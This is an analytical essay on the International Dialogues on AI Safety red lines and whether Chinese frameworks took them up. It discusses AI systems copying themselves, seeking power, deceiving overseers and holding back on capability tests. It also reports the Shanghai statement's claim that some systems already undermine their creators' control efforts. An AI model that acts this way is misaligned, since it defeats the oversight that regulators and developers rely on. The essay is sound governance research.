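# The International Dialogues on AI Safety red lines and their uptake in Chinese AI risk documents

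## The dialogues, the Chinese documents and how influence can be shown

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings where scientists and policy specialists, mostly from China, North America and Europe, discuss extreme risks from artificial intelligence and sign a joint statement. The group has met five times since October 2023. At its second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, it proposed five "red lines" for AI. They rule out systems that copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

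Similar categories now appear in Chinese documents. The closest match is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published it in July 2025 (Framework 1.0) and revised it in 2026 (Framework 2.0). A series of official standards documents and an industry pledge touch on some of the same dangers.

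It is easy to show that the categories in Chinese risk documents resemble the dialogues' red lines, but much harder to show that they came from the dialogues. People had worried about self-copying or deceptive machines long before the Beijing meeting, and the Chinese scientists who signed there brought their own ideas. "Uptake" here means the stronger claim, that a category or structure in a later document can be traced to an earlier one.

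### What Track II talks are

Track I diplomacy is official negotiation between governments. In Track II talks, private experts from countries that distrust each other meet without a mandate to negotiate, and often brief their own officials afterwards. Joseph Montville, who worked at the US State Department, coined the two terms in 1981. The best-known Track II case is Pugwash, which brought together people from both sides of the Iron Curtain and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Such talks influence official diplomacy through a "transfer of ideas, and sometimes of people", according to Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015).

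Kaye (2007), in *Talking to the Enemy*, studied Track II talks in the Middle East and South Asia. The book's summary describes three stages on the way to policy. Organisers first introduce a small group of influential people to new concepts and a shared vocabulary. Those people then have to win over a wider circle through the media, parliaments, universities and campaign groups, and most efforts stall here. The ideas appear in doctrine or agreements only after that. Kaye found that dialogues rarely produce dramatic shifts and that any notable influence takes a long time. In one successful case, India and Pakistan now notify each other of ballistic missile tests, a measure that Track II forums had discussed first. In another, Indian policymakers who had attended workshops repackaged the outsiders' proposals as an Indian initiative, which shows that an idea can be adopted without credit to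 its source.

*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a report by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, cites organisers of such talks who said both sides assume that participants will brief their officials. Founders Pledge has a stake here, since it recommends funding FAR.AI, the non-profit that housed IDAIS in its early years. Much Track II discussion is confidential by design, so outsiders have nothing to compare later policy with. Unlike most of these efforts, IDAIS publishes its conclusions with the signatories' names.

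### Who runs IDAIS and where it has met

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

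The 2023 meeting, usually called IDAIS-Oxford, took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its statement, which Russell's research centre, CHAI, published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), already recommended "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it and all its copies down immediately. The statement did not list the lines. The scientists did that at the Beijing meeting on 10 and 11 March 2024, which the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), a release from the organisers' side. The proposal therefore reached officials directly, but expressing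 enthusiasm in a closed meeting did not commit them to adopting it.

At the September 2024 dialogue in Venice, participants turned to enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes the aim as concrete proposals to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines. It dates the event to 6–8 September, while the IDAIS page gives 5–8 September. EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists "early warning thresholds" among the session topics.

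The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, dealt mainly with AI deception. Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of its hosts, released Framework 1.0 within days of the closing session.

The London dialogue followed on 17–19 April 2026 at the Royal Society, with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Its statement shifted the emphasis to misuse. It warns that criminals and terrorists with few resources are about to gain cyberattack abilities that only states had, and that biological misuse is not far behind. Tsinghua AIR's Chinese-language news item *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints the statement in full, and Tsinghua University's news item *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises it in English.

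### The Chinese organisations

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and also runs a centre for safe and trustworthy AI. Its director, Zhou Bowen, wrote the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety should advance at the same rate as capability (a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other). Concordia AI, its partner on the framework, is a safety and governance research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Its founder, Brian Tse, told The Standard in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how they frame and rank them.

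Concordia AI also reports on the Chinese scene in English. Its *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, is a main source for several of the organisations here. The recap is careful work, but Concordia AI is also a participant. It co-wrote Framework 1.0, and Tse signed the Shanghai statement.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state-affiliated think tank that advises on policy, evaluates AI systems and helps set standards. Together with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), it promotes voluntary safety commitments for companies. Seventeen firms signed in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025.

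TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts the *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) dates the earlier versions to 2024 and 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Framework 1.0 and 2.0 have similar version numbers but a separate origin, as they come from the laboratory and a research group.

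The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of leading Chinese institutions, appeared in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in France. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that the institutions behind it had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI took this as the first public confirmation of state backing.

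Z.AI, until recently called Zhipu AI, is the commercial developer of the GLM family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and modify. Its founder signed the Beijing statement and its chief scientist signed the Venice statement, so it is a natural place to look for uptake inside a company.

### Red lines, yellow lines and frameworks

A red line is a limit that must never be crossed, such as a river town's rule that water must never come over the embankment. A yellow line is an earlier warning point, such as a mark on the bridge a metre below the top of the embankment. When the river reaches the mark, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the fire service starts filling sandbags and somebody watches the gauge all night. The town's flood plan sets out who reads the gauge, how often, and who orders people to leave.

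In AI, a red line is a behaviour, capability or outcome that someone has declared unacceptable. A yellow line is an early-warning indicator that a model may be nearing a red line and needs stronger safeguards. The Venice statement's "early-warning threshold" is a similar concept, defined as a capability level at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. A frontier safety framework is a document that says how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

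The comparison makes AI risk look easier to measure than it is. Anyone can read the height of a river, but a model's ability to deceive or copy itself shows up only in tests, which can miss it. It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof. The Venice statement, included in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it on developers, who must demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones.

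### The timeline

A statement cannot have influenced a document that came before it, so the order of events already settles a few questions. Two further sources supply official dates. NDTV's *Explained* follows the passages in Chinese policy on loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports the release of TC260's latest version.

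| Date | Dialogues | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford; statement dated 31 October | | CHAI |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing; the five red lines | | *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* |
| July 2024 | | Zhou Bowen presents the AI-45° Law and suggests yellow and red lines for AI | Concordia AI |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | | IDAIS |
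| September 2024 | | TC260's governance framework 1.0 | NDTV |
| December 2024 | | Seventeen companies sign the AI safety commitments | Concordia AI |
| February 2025 | | CnAISDA makes its first appearance, in France | Concordia AI |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | | IDAIS |
| 26–28 July 2025 | | World AI Conference: Framework 1.0 and updated company commitments | Concordia AI |
| September 2025 | | TC260's governance framework 2.0 | NDTV |
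| 17–19 April 2026 | London | | Tsinghua AIR |
| May 2026 | | Three state agencies issue a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk | The Standard |
| July 2026 | | Framework 2.0; Xi Jinping says AI should "always remain under human control" | NDTV, for the speech |
| 14 September 2026 | | TC260's governance framework 3.0 | China Daily |

Framework 1.0 came out days after the Shanghai meeting ended, together with a long technical report on tests of 18 models. That work must have taken more than a few days, so the Shanghai statement could not have been the framework's source unless people involved in both were already sharing drafts. The other possible sources are the Beijing and Venice statements. The first version of TC260's document appeared in the same month as the Venice statement, so only the Beijing statement is a realistic candidate for its source.

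The yellow lines are harder to attribute to the dialogues, because Zhou suggested them in July 2024, two months before the scientists in Venice discussed early-warning thresholds. The idea may have spread from Shanghai to Venice, or Zhou and the Venice scientists may both have taken it from the safety policies that Western AI companies were already publishing.

### Four tests for influence

The simplest test of influence is whether a document cites the dialogues. A citation proves that the drafters knew the statement and were willing to say so, but not that they took their categories from it, since writers also cite texts that agree with what they had already decided. A missing citation proves even less, as the Indian officials' repackaged proposals show. Kaye also found that ideas gain ground when local elites see them as serving their own interests and not as a favour to outsiders. A Chinese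 committee could have similar reasons not to mention a meeting with foreign organisers, though that is an inference from other regions.

Two texts can share wording and structure even when neither cites the other. RAND's summary gives the example of senior Iranian advisers whose talks mirrored the language of Middle Eastern Track II groups. A match is stronger evidence of a connection when the shared feature is unusual. It means almost nothing that two lists both mention biological weapons, but an odd grouping of risks that appears in both is worth explaining. Such a match shows that the texts are related, but not which influenced the other or whether both copied a third.

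The dialogue statements and the Chinese documents may also share authors, since the circle of people involved is small. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists the researcher Yawen Duan under both Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum. Shared authorship proves that a channel existed but not which way the ideas flowed, because a Chinese scientist may have carried a category into the dialogue as easily as out of it. Signatures do not establish authorship, because dozens of people sign each statement and some of them may not have helped draft it.

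The hardest test is whether the category would have appeared without the dialogues. On cyberattacks, for example, the London statement warned in April 2026 that AI was putting advanced attacks within reach of small groups, and the preface to TC260's version 3.0, five months later, describes a leap in automated, large-scale attacks. But in the same month as version 3.0, as The Standard reports, China's state security minister warned in print that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger the country's critical infrastructure. TC260 therefore had every reason to write about cyberattacks whether or not any of its members had read the London statement. A document passes this test only when no other source of this kind accounts for the category. Even then, the dialogues are only the best explanation anyone has found, since nobody can list everything that a drafting committee has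 read.

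## What the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements say

The Beijing red lines are five short passages, and most of their meaning depends on single words. A later document can reuse the name of a line, such as "deception", without the words that set its scope, so any comparison has to start from the exact text. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, holds a full copy of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). All five lines open with nearly the same words ("No AI system should"), but the verbs that follow differ.

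| Red line | Key words in the text | What the line forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself" | A capability |
| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors" | An effect on what people can do |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" | A capability, above a certain level of harm |
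| Deception | "able to consistently cause" designers or regulators to misunderstand | A capability to mislead overseers |

These differences determine when a system is in breach. A system breaches a capability ban as soon as it is able to do what is prohibited, even if it never has, but breaches an action ban only when it acts. Whether it breaches an effect ban depends partly on circumstances outside the system. For example, a chatbot that explains something dangerous helps users a great deal if they could not find the explanation elsewhere, but very little if it is in any library.

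### Copying, power, weapons and cyberattacks

The red line on replication covers exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it also applies to a model that trains its own successor. The system must not be able to do this "without explicit human approval and assistance", so both are required. On a literal reading, a model crosses the line if a person approves the copying but the model does all the work, because it can copy itself without assistance. Approval must also be "explicit", so broad permissions on a company's servers do not count as approval to copy.

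The meaning of "able" is less clear. To copy itself, a model has to reach its own weights (the stored numbers that make up the model), find a machine powerful enough to run them, and start a working copy there. If a company secures its model's weights, the model may be unable to copy itself on the company's systems but able to do so elsewhere. A tester has to choose between measuring the model alone and measuring it together with its safeguards, and the wording allows either. Open-weight models leave less room for choice, since anyone can run them outside the developer's safeguards. Self-improvement is even harder to test, because the tester would have to let the model modify or train a system, check whether the result is at least as capable as the original, and track how much human help went into it.

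The power-seeking line is the only one that depends purely on what a system does, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the word "unduly". An AI agent that asks for access to a calendar so that it can book a meeting has gained a little influence, and nobody would mind. An agent that gives itself administrator rights to finish the same job faster has probably gone too far. It is harder to judge an agent that persuades staff to send it more and more decisions, and the scientists did not say who should judge such cases. A tester could set tasks that offer more access, money or computing power than the job requires and record how often the model takes the surplus, but somebody would first have to decide what each job requires. Good results would also be weak evidence of how the model behaves in situations the tests did not cover.

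For weapons, the important word is "substantially". Applying it requires comparing what people can do with the AI system and without it, a difference specialists call "uplift". Researchers usually measure uplift by giving two similar groups the same task and letting only one use the model. The result depends heavily on who the "actors" are. A model might help a chemistry student a lot and a state weapons laboratory not at all, and the Beijing text covers both without distinguishing them.

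The second half of the sentence could be read as forbidding AI systems from violating the biological or chemical weapons convention, or from helping others violate it. The second reading makes more sense because the treaties bind states. On that reading, the red line also covers producing and stockpiling biological and chemical weapons, which the conventions ban, but for nuclear weapons it covers only design.

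The London signatories later gave an example of such a comparison. Tsinghua AIR's copy of their statement cites controlled studies in which AI systems gave "substantial" uplift in writing virology protocols over internet access alone. The Beijing statement uses similar wording but names no baseline. Writing a laboratory protocol falls far short of designing a weapon, and the London signatories did not declare that any system had crossed the red line.

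The cyber line covers only attacks that a system carries out "autonomously" and that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". If a model writes malicious code and a human hacker runs the attack, the model is not in breach, however bad the damage. The scientists put no figure on "serious", and a loss that would close a village clinic would be negligible for a bank. Testers also cannot let a model attack real targets, so they have to use imitation networks and estimate what the damage would have been outside. The London text again comes very close to describing a breach. Its signatories wrote that some frontier systems can now execute operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, but they did not mention the Beijing cyber line.

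### Why the deception line depends on the other four

The deception red line forbids only systems that can consistently lead their designers or regulators to misjudge their "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". Those four lines cover copying, power-seeking, weapons and cyberattacks. A chatbot that invents court cases for a lawyer does not breach the deception line, because the lie concerns none of these and the lawyer is neither a designer nor a regulator.

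The other four red lines also depend on the deception line, because tests for them are only useful while it holds. If a model fails a test of whether it can copy itself, it either lacks the skill or held back. A regulator who can't detect holding back learns nothing from the failure. The same is true of tests of weapons knowledge and hacking.

This makes deception hard to test. To show that a regulator has misjudged a model's ability to copy itself, someone has to know the real ability, which nobody does if the model deceives consistently. Researchers can partly get around this by training a model to hide an ability and having a second team try to find out what it can do. That exercise tests the auditors, but it cannot prove that a different model, not trained this way, is hiding nothing.

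Testers at least do not have to prove intent under the red line headed "Deception", because its wording covers only a result, the misunderstanding. A model that misreads its instructions in every test, and so always looks weaker than it is, would count as misleading the regulator without any plan to do so. The word "consistently" favours the developer, since a single misleading answer is not enough to cross the line.

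Because this construction is unusual, anyone tracing the categories can also check whether a later list treats deception as concealing the ability to cross the other lines on that list.

The organisers' summary dropped most of these distinctions. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators, or that enable mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. It omits the words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently". It also turns the line on power seeking into a limit on capability, which might rule out any competent agent. Noema inserted the same summary in brackets when it printed the Venice statement. A Chinese drafter who knew the lines only from the publicity would therefore have seen a simpler and stricter list than the one the scientists signed.

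### What else Beijing asked for

A longer "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement" follows the list. In it, the scientists asked governments to immediately start registering AI models and training runs (the long computations that produce a model) above certain levels of computing power or capability. Governments would then know about the most advanced systems inside their borders and have some means of stopping dangerous ones from spreading. The 2023 statement, which CHAI published, had already called for mandatory registration and included open-source copies and derivatives, which the Beijing text does not mention.

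The proposal on market access was new. The scientists wanted every country's regulators to adopt globally aligned requirements, and they wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on an international audit of whether its rules met the standard. The auditors would judge each country's regulation and leave the companies to the national regulator. Even a careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its country's rules were lax, which would give it a reason to press its government for stricter ones. The proposal would require China and the United States each to let outside auditors judge their laws.

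The burden of proof falls on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The scientists gave three examples of how to do this: rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. An evaluation shows that a model did not cross a line in the tests. A quantitative guarantee limits the probability that it ever will, and a proof would rule it out completely if the proof's assumptions hold. The examples are joined by "or", so a developer could choose evaluations, the weakest of the three.

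The scientists also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, repeating a demand from Ditchley Park. The one-third share is the only number in the statement.

The Beijing statement omits the shutdown rule from Ditchley Park and has only a general phrase about giving governments "levers" over dangerous models.

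### Venice: early-warning thresholds and safety cases

Six months later in Venice, the scientists kept the list unchanged and added a stage before it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains the full text. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) contains the same English text and the official Chinese translation.

A red line alone gives a regulator little to act on until a system is about to cross it, when even testing the system may be dangerous. An early-warning threshold lets the regulator act at a lower level of capability. For example, evaluators might divide self-copying into ten steps, from finding the weights to keeping a copy running, and set the threshold at six steps completed without help. (These numbers are invented, as the signatories gave none.) A model that completes two steps would need only "limited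 testing and evaluation". A model that completes seven would not have crossed the red line, but its developer would have to give the regulator a safety case.

The Venice signatories defined a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that a system's design is safe. They took the idea from other branches of engineering where failures can kill people. For sufficiently advanced systems, the analysis should also cover the company, including whether its incentives favour safety and who is accountable for mistakes. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. Outside auditors should have enough access to staff, systems and records to check the developer's claims. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody runs it in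 an environment the safety case did not cover.

The Venice statement raised the standard of proof. In Beijing, rigorous testing was one acceptable way to show that a system was safe. The Venice statement says that tests give only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model and cannot provide guarantees for advanced systems, though testing is still enough for systems below the capability threshold.

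Thresholds suit some of the Beijing lines better than others. A model's skill at copying itself or hacking can rise gradually, so a warning level makes sense for either, and uplift studies could provide one for weapons. Power seeking is harder because it is an action that corresponds to no obvious capability level. An evaluator could measure how well a model plans and persuades, but every useful agent needs those skills, so almost every leading model would soon cross a threshold based on them.

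The Venice signatories wrote that their approach to thresholds "builds on and harmonizes" existing voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. A later Chinese framework could therefore have taken its thresholds directly from those policies rather than from the Venice statement.

The wording might help a little to tell the two sources apart. The Chinese translation of the Venice statement renders "early-warning thresholds" as 预警阈值. It also uses 预警 ("early warning") in translating "tripwires", which belong to a separate proposal on emergency preparedness. It never uses the Chinese term for "yellow line". It translates "safety case" in three ways: as a highly credible argument, as the literal 安全案例 ("safety case") and, most often, as 安全报告 ("safety report"). A requirement for a safety report in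 a Chinese document may therefore come from the Venice statement, but it may also be unrelated.

The version of the statement printed in Noema differs from the official text in places. In Noema's version, a safety case has to show a "low probability of harm" in a transparent and explainable way, and funds for safety research should eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the official text, the funds grow to "a significant fraction". Noema probably printed a draft, in which case the scientists dropped the one-third target before they published the statement.

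The rest of the Venice statement deals with relations between states. The scientists wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that every country adopts a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The statement mentions market access again, this time as one example of an incentive. The scientists also asked for research into verification, so that states could check developers' claims about their models and perhaps, later, the claims of other states. Possible tools include independent audits, software that records what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

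### Shanghai: lines for behaviour

In July 2025, the Shanghai signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Concordia AI points out that the earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future.

The organisers describe the support for this claim as several examples and case studies. A case study can show that a model has resisted control at least once, under some conditions, but not how often this happens, which matters because the Beijing deception line applies only to systems that mislead "consistently". Concordia AI also quotes a more cautious passage, in which future advanced systems "may" deceive people and escape control. The signatories were therefore reporting early signs in present systems, and they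 do not say in either account that a system had crossed a red line.

The Shanghai statement calls on developers to provide safety assurance through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. It calls on researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, and on the international community to set "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI describes these red lines as "behavioral".

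The change from capabilities to behaviour affects which models are in breach. A model that can copy itself but never does so breaches the Beijing replication line, but would not breach a rule against the act of copying. Behaviour is also easier to verify in one respect, because an inspector can look for it in a log without having to draw out a hidden ability. But a rule that a model must "never" do something is hard to enforce, because no inspector can watch every use of a model in every country, and logs reveal a forbidden act only after it has happened. Capability tests are indirect, but they can give a warning beforehand. The term "propensity" is meant to fill that gap by covering how inclined a model is to do something, and the Beijing deception line already paired "likelihood" with "capability" in the same way.

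Neither the organisers' page nor Concordia AI's recap lists any red lines from the Shanghai statement. The same organisers listed every line when they summarised the Beijing statement, so they would probably have done so again if there had been a new list. Most likely, the Shanghai signatories called for red lines and left governments to draw them. If so, the Shanghai statement could have contributed only its emphasis on behaviour and verification to later Chinese documents, not their specific categories.

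### London: misuse comes first

The London statement of April 2026 concentrates on misuse and treats loss of control mainly as a more distant danger. It does not use the phrase "red line". Its signatories asked governments and developers to agree on cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before deployment and, where necessary, a delayed release. They wanted a legal compact behind these thresholds because they did not trust voluntary commitments alone. They singled out open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, and suggested that developers filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

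### Gaps, and the reply that Beijing was only a start

An obvious objection to the statements is that a regulator could not apply them as written. The Beijing red lines contain no measurable limit. Registration starts above "certain" thresholds, and a loss has to be "serious". There is also no enforcer. The Beijing statement called for multilateral institutions, and the Venice and Shanghai statements each called for an international body, but the meetings created no such body.

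The scientists called the list of red lines in the Beijing statement "non-exhaustive" and said they would build on it at future dialogues. They also wrote that methods for applying the lines still had to be developed, and in Venice they added that the lines needed more scientific consensus. As private scientists, they cannot appoint anyone to enforce the lines.

This is a fair answer to the criticism that the list is incomplete. It is a weaker defence of vague words such as "unduly", since a short list can still be precise. Scientists may not be the right people to define those words. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of a Tsinghua research centre, Dong argues that scientists can decide which capabilities to test and what evidence to require, but that it is naive to think verification could take all the politics out of the technology. Dong's first example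 of a political question is where to place red lines.

The dialogues have also largely not kept their promise to build on the list. Venice added mechanisms to support the red lines, the accounts of Shanghai name no new ones, and the phrase no longer appeared in London. The list grew elsewhere. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable meeting, covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but also has chapters on manipulation and children's safety, critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and human rights. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent figures backed during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, still called for governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Beijing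 statement, wants to move beyond preventing risks to "optimizing symbiosis" between people and machines, as he writes in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*.

Defenders of the dialogues can say that they always aimed for influence and never had the power to enforce. Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, said in the organisers' announcement *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference for their policies. He did not name a policy, and as a convener he has an interest in the claim. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, is a more detached source. It credits Track II statements, including those from Ditchley Park and Beijing, with informing later official negotiations, which is a weaker form of influence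 than supplying the categories for a Chinese risk framework.

The defence that the Beijing statement was only a start has weakened over time. In March 2024 the scientists wrote that the methods for applying the red lines should be ready before there was "a meaningful risk" of anyone crossing them. In July 2025 they reported in Shanghai that some systems were already undermining their creators' control, and in April 2026 the London signatories described hacking abilities very close to what the Beijing cyber line forbids. By then, nobody in the dialogues had published a figure for what counts as "serious".

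## Chinese authors who cite the statements, and signatories who wrote Chinese frameworks

Chinese researchers have used the red lines despite their vague wording. In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing meeting, four researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory named IDAIS and its five red lines in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). The paper also lists the Venice statement in its bibliography. This is the strongest direct evidence of uptake, because the paper names its source and the link doesn't have to be inferred from similar wording.

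Even so, the laboratory may only have added the red lines to an already finished scheme. Its director, Zhou Bowen, had described that scheme publicly five months earlier, so the two versions can be compared.

### What the laboratory took from Beijing

The paper is a position paper by Yang Chao, Lu Chaochao, Wang Yingchun and Zhou, and it reports no experiment. They write in the abstract that, despite safety proposals and warnings, "comprehensive guidelines balancing AI safety and capability remain lacking". To fill this gap, they propose the AI-45° Law and a "Causal Ladder" that sorts safety research into levels on the way to trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

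Zhou presented the law at the World AI Conference on 4 July 2024. According to a same-day report in a Shanghai newspaper, *以共商促共享 以善治促善智* (郜, 叶 and colleagues, 2024), he explained that progress may fluctuate around the 45-degree line in the short term but must not stay below it for long. It must not stay above the line for long either, since that would hold back development and industrial use.

Under a rule like this, capability can rise indefinitely as long as safety keeps pace, even to the point where a model can copy itself. Safety and capability also have no common unit, so two people could disagree about which side of the line a laboratory is on. The law lacks a list of things that no system may do however good the safety research is, and red lines provide one. That is probably why the paper has a section on them. The Beijing list was a convenient choice, since well-known Chinese and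 Western scientists had already signed it.

The Beijing statement does not fit the AI-45° Law perfectly. Its signatories set no upper limit on caution and, according to IDAIS, asked for "at least one third" of AI research budgets to go to safety. But Zhou also treats a lasting excess of safety over capability as a fault. The laboratory therefore put the Beijing red lines inside a principle that the signatories had never endorsed.

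None of the four authors signed the Beijing statement. According to IDAIS's published lists, Yang and Lu first signed in Venice in September 2024, and Zhou and Wang are on none of the four lists from 2023 to 2025. Their decision to repeat the red lines is therefore more informative than a signatory's would be, because scientists who quote their own earlier statement show only that they have not changed their minds.

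Yang and Lu signed the Venice statement, which tells developers to respect red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". Three months later, a paper with Yang and Lu as its first and second authors named those lines. The lines most likely reached the paper through the Venice meeting, though both could have read the public Beijing text in March. This is the only case in which the people who may have brought an idea from the dialogues into a Chinese document are known by name.

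### The yellow line and the Venice passage

The paper discusses the yellow line immediately after the red lines. The yellow line resembles the early-warning threshold in the Venice statement, so the laboratory may have taken it from there, as it took the red lines from the Beijing statement.

The bibliography weakens that conclusion. References 2 and 3 are the Beijing and Venice statements, but references 1 and 4 are to the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, an American AI company. Reference 24 is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple and colleagues, which argues that developers should give quantitative guarantees of safety. In the text IDAIS released, the Venice passage on thresholds contains five ideas, most of which could have come from these other works.

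| Phrase in the Venice statement | Where else the idea was available to the laboratory |
|---|---|
| red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement" | The Beijing statement, and nowhere else |
| "early-warning thresholds" for capability | Anthropic's policy, which also sets capability levels |
| "builds on and harmonizes" commitments "such as responsible scaling policies" | Anthropic's policy itself |
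| "limited testing and evaluation" below the threshold, "more rigorous assurance mechanisms" above it | Anthropic's policy, which requires more of more capable models |
| "a quantitative analysis" that would convince scientists | Dalrymple and colleagues, on quantitative guarantees |

Only the first row can be traced to the dialogues alone. For the other rows, the laboratory cited the alternative sources directly, so it did not need to rely on the Venice statement.

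*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, is less independent of the dialogues than it looks. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the four conveners of the dialogues. Both had signed the Beijing statement, which already includes the phrase "quantitative guarantees". A laboratory that read the paper but not the Venice statement would still have been reading work by participants in the dialogues. This makes it hard to separate the influence of the IDAIS meetings from that of the scientists who attend them.

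### What Zhou said in July 2024

Zhou reportedly suggested the yellow line two months before the Venice dialogue, which also counts against the idea that it originated there. The evidence is one sentence that Concordia AI wrote a year later, in its recap of the 2025 World AI Conference, saying that he proposed "yellow (warning) lines and red lines for AI".

The newspaper report by 郜 and colleagues from the day of the speech is fairly detailed but does not mention red or yellow lines. According to the report, Zhou discussed public worries about data leaks, copyright, misuse for forgery and disinformation, bias, jobs and, last, the loss of human control, which he introduced as a plot from science-fiction films. He said these risks had begun to show but were still mostly potential. To show how seriously scientists took them, he mentioned the open letter of May 2023, in which hundreds of researchers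 and public figures compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The report does not record him mentioning the dialogues.

He blamed an imbalance in investment, saying that capability was growing exponentially while safety techniques such as red-teaming, guardrails and evaluation were scattered and came after the fact. He then described the ladder's three rungs. On the first, developers train a model to follow human preferences. On the second, researchers intervene in the system to find out what causes its behaviour. On the third, the system can examine the effects of its own actions, so that it performs well without crossing "safety and moral boundaries" (安全和道德边界). This general phrase, which has no list attached, is the closest the newspaper's version comes to a red line.

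Zhou spoke again the next day, at an AI safety forum that Concordia AI organised during the conference. According to Concordia AI's summary (2024), he warned about systemic risks to society, malicious use and possible loss of control, and called for investment in safety to catch up. Again, the summary of his remarks doesn't mention red or yellow lines, though it does mention red lines in other speakers' remarks.

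A short summary leaves out most of a speech, so Zhou may well have shown a slide with both lines that no reporter mentioned. Concordia AI, writing in the summer of 2025, may also have merged the July speech with the December paper, which includes both lines. Its staff were at the 2024 conference and know Zhou's work well, so their memory deserves some weight. But the July date for the yellow line is less certain than the dates of the published statements, which weakens any argument that depends on it.

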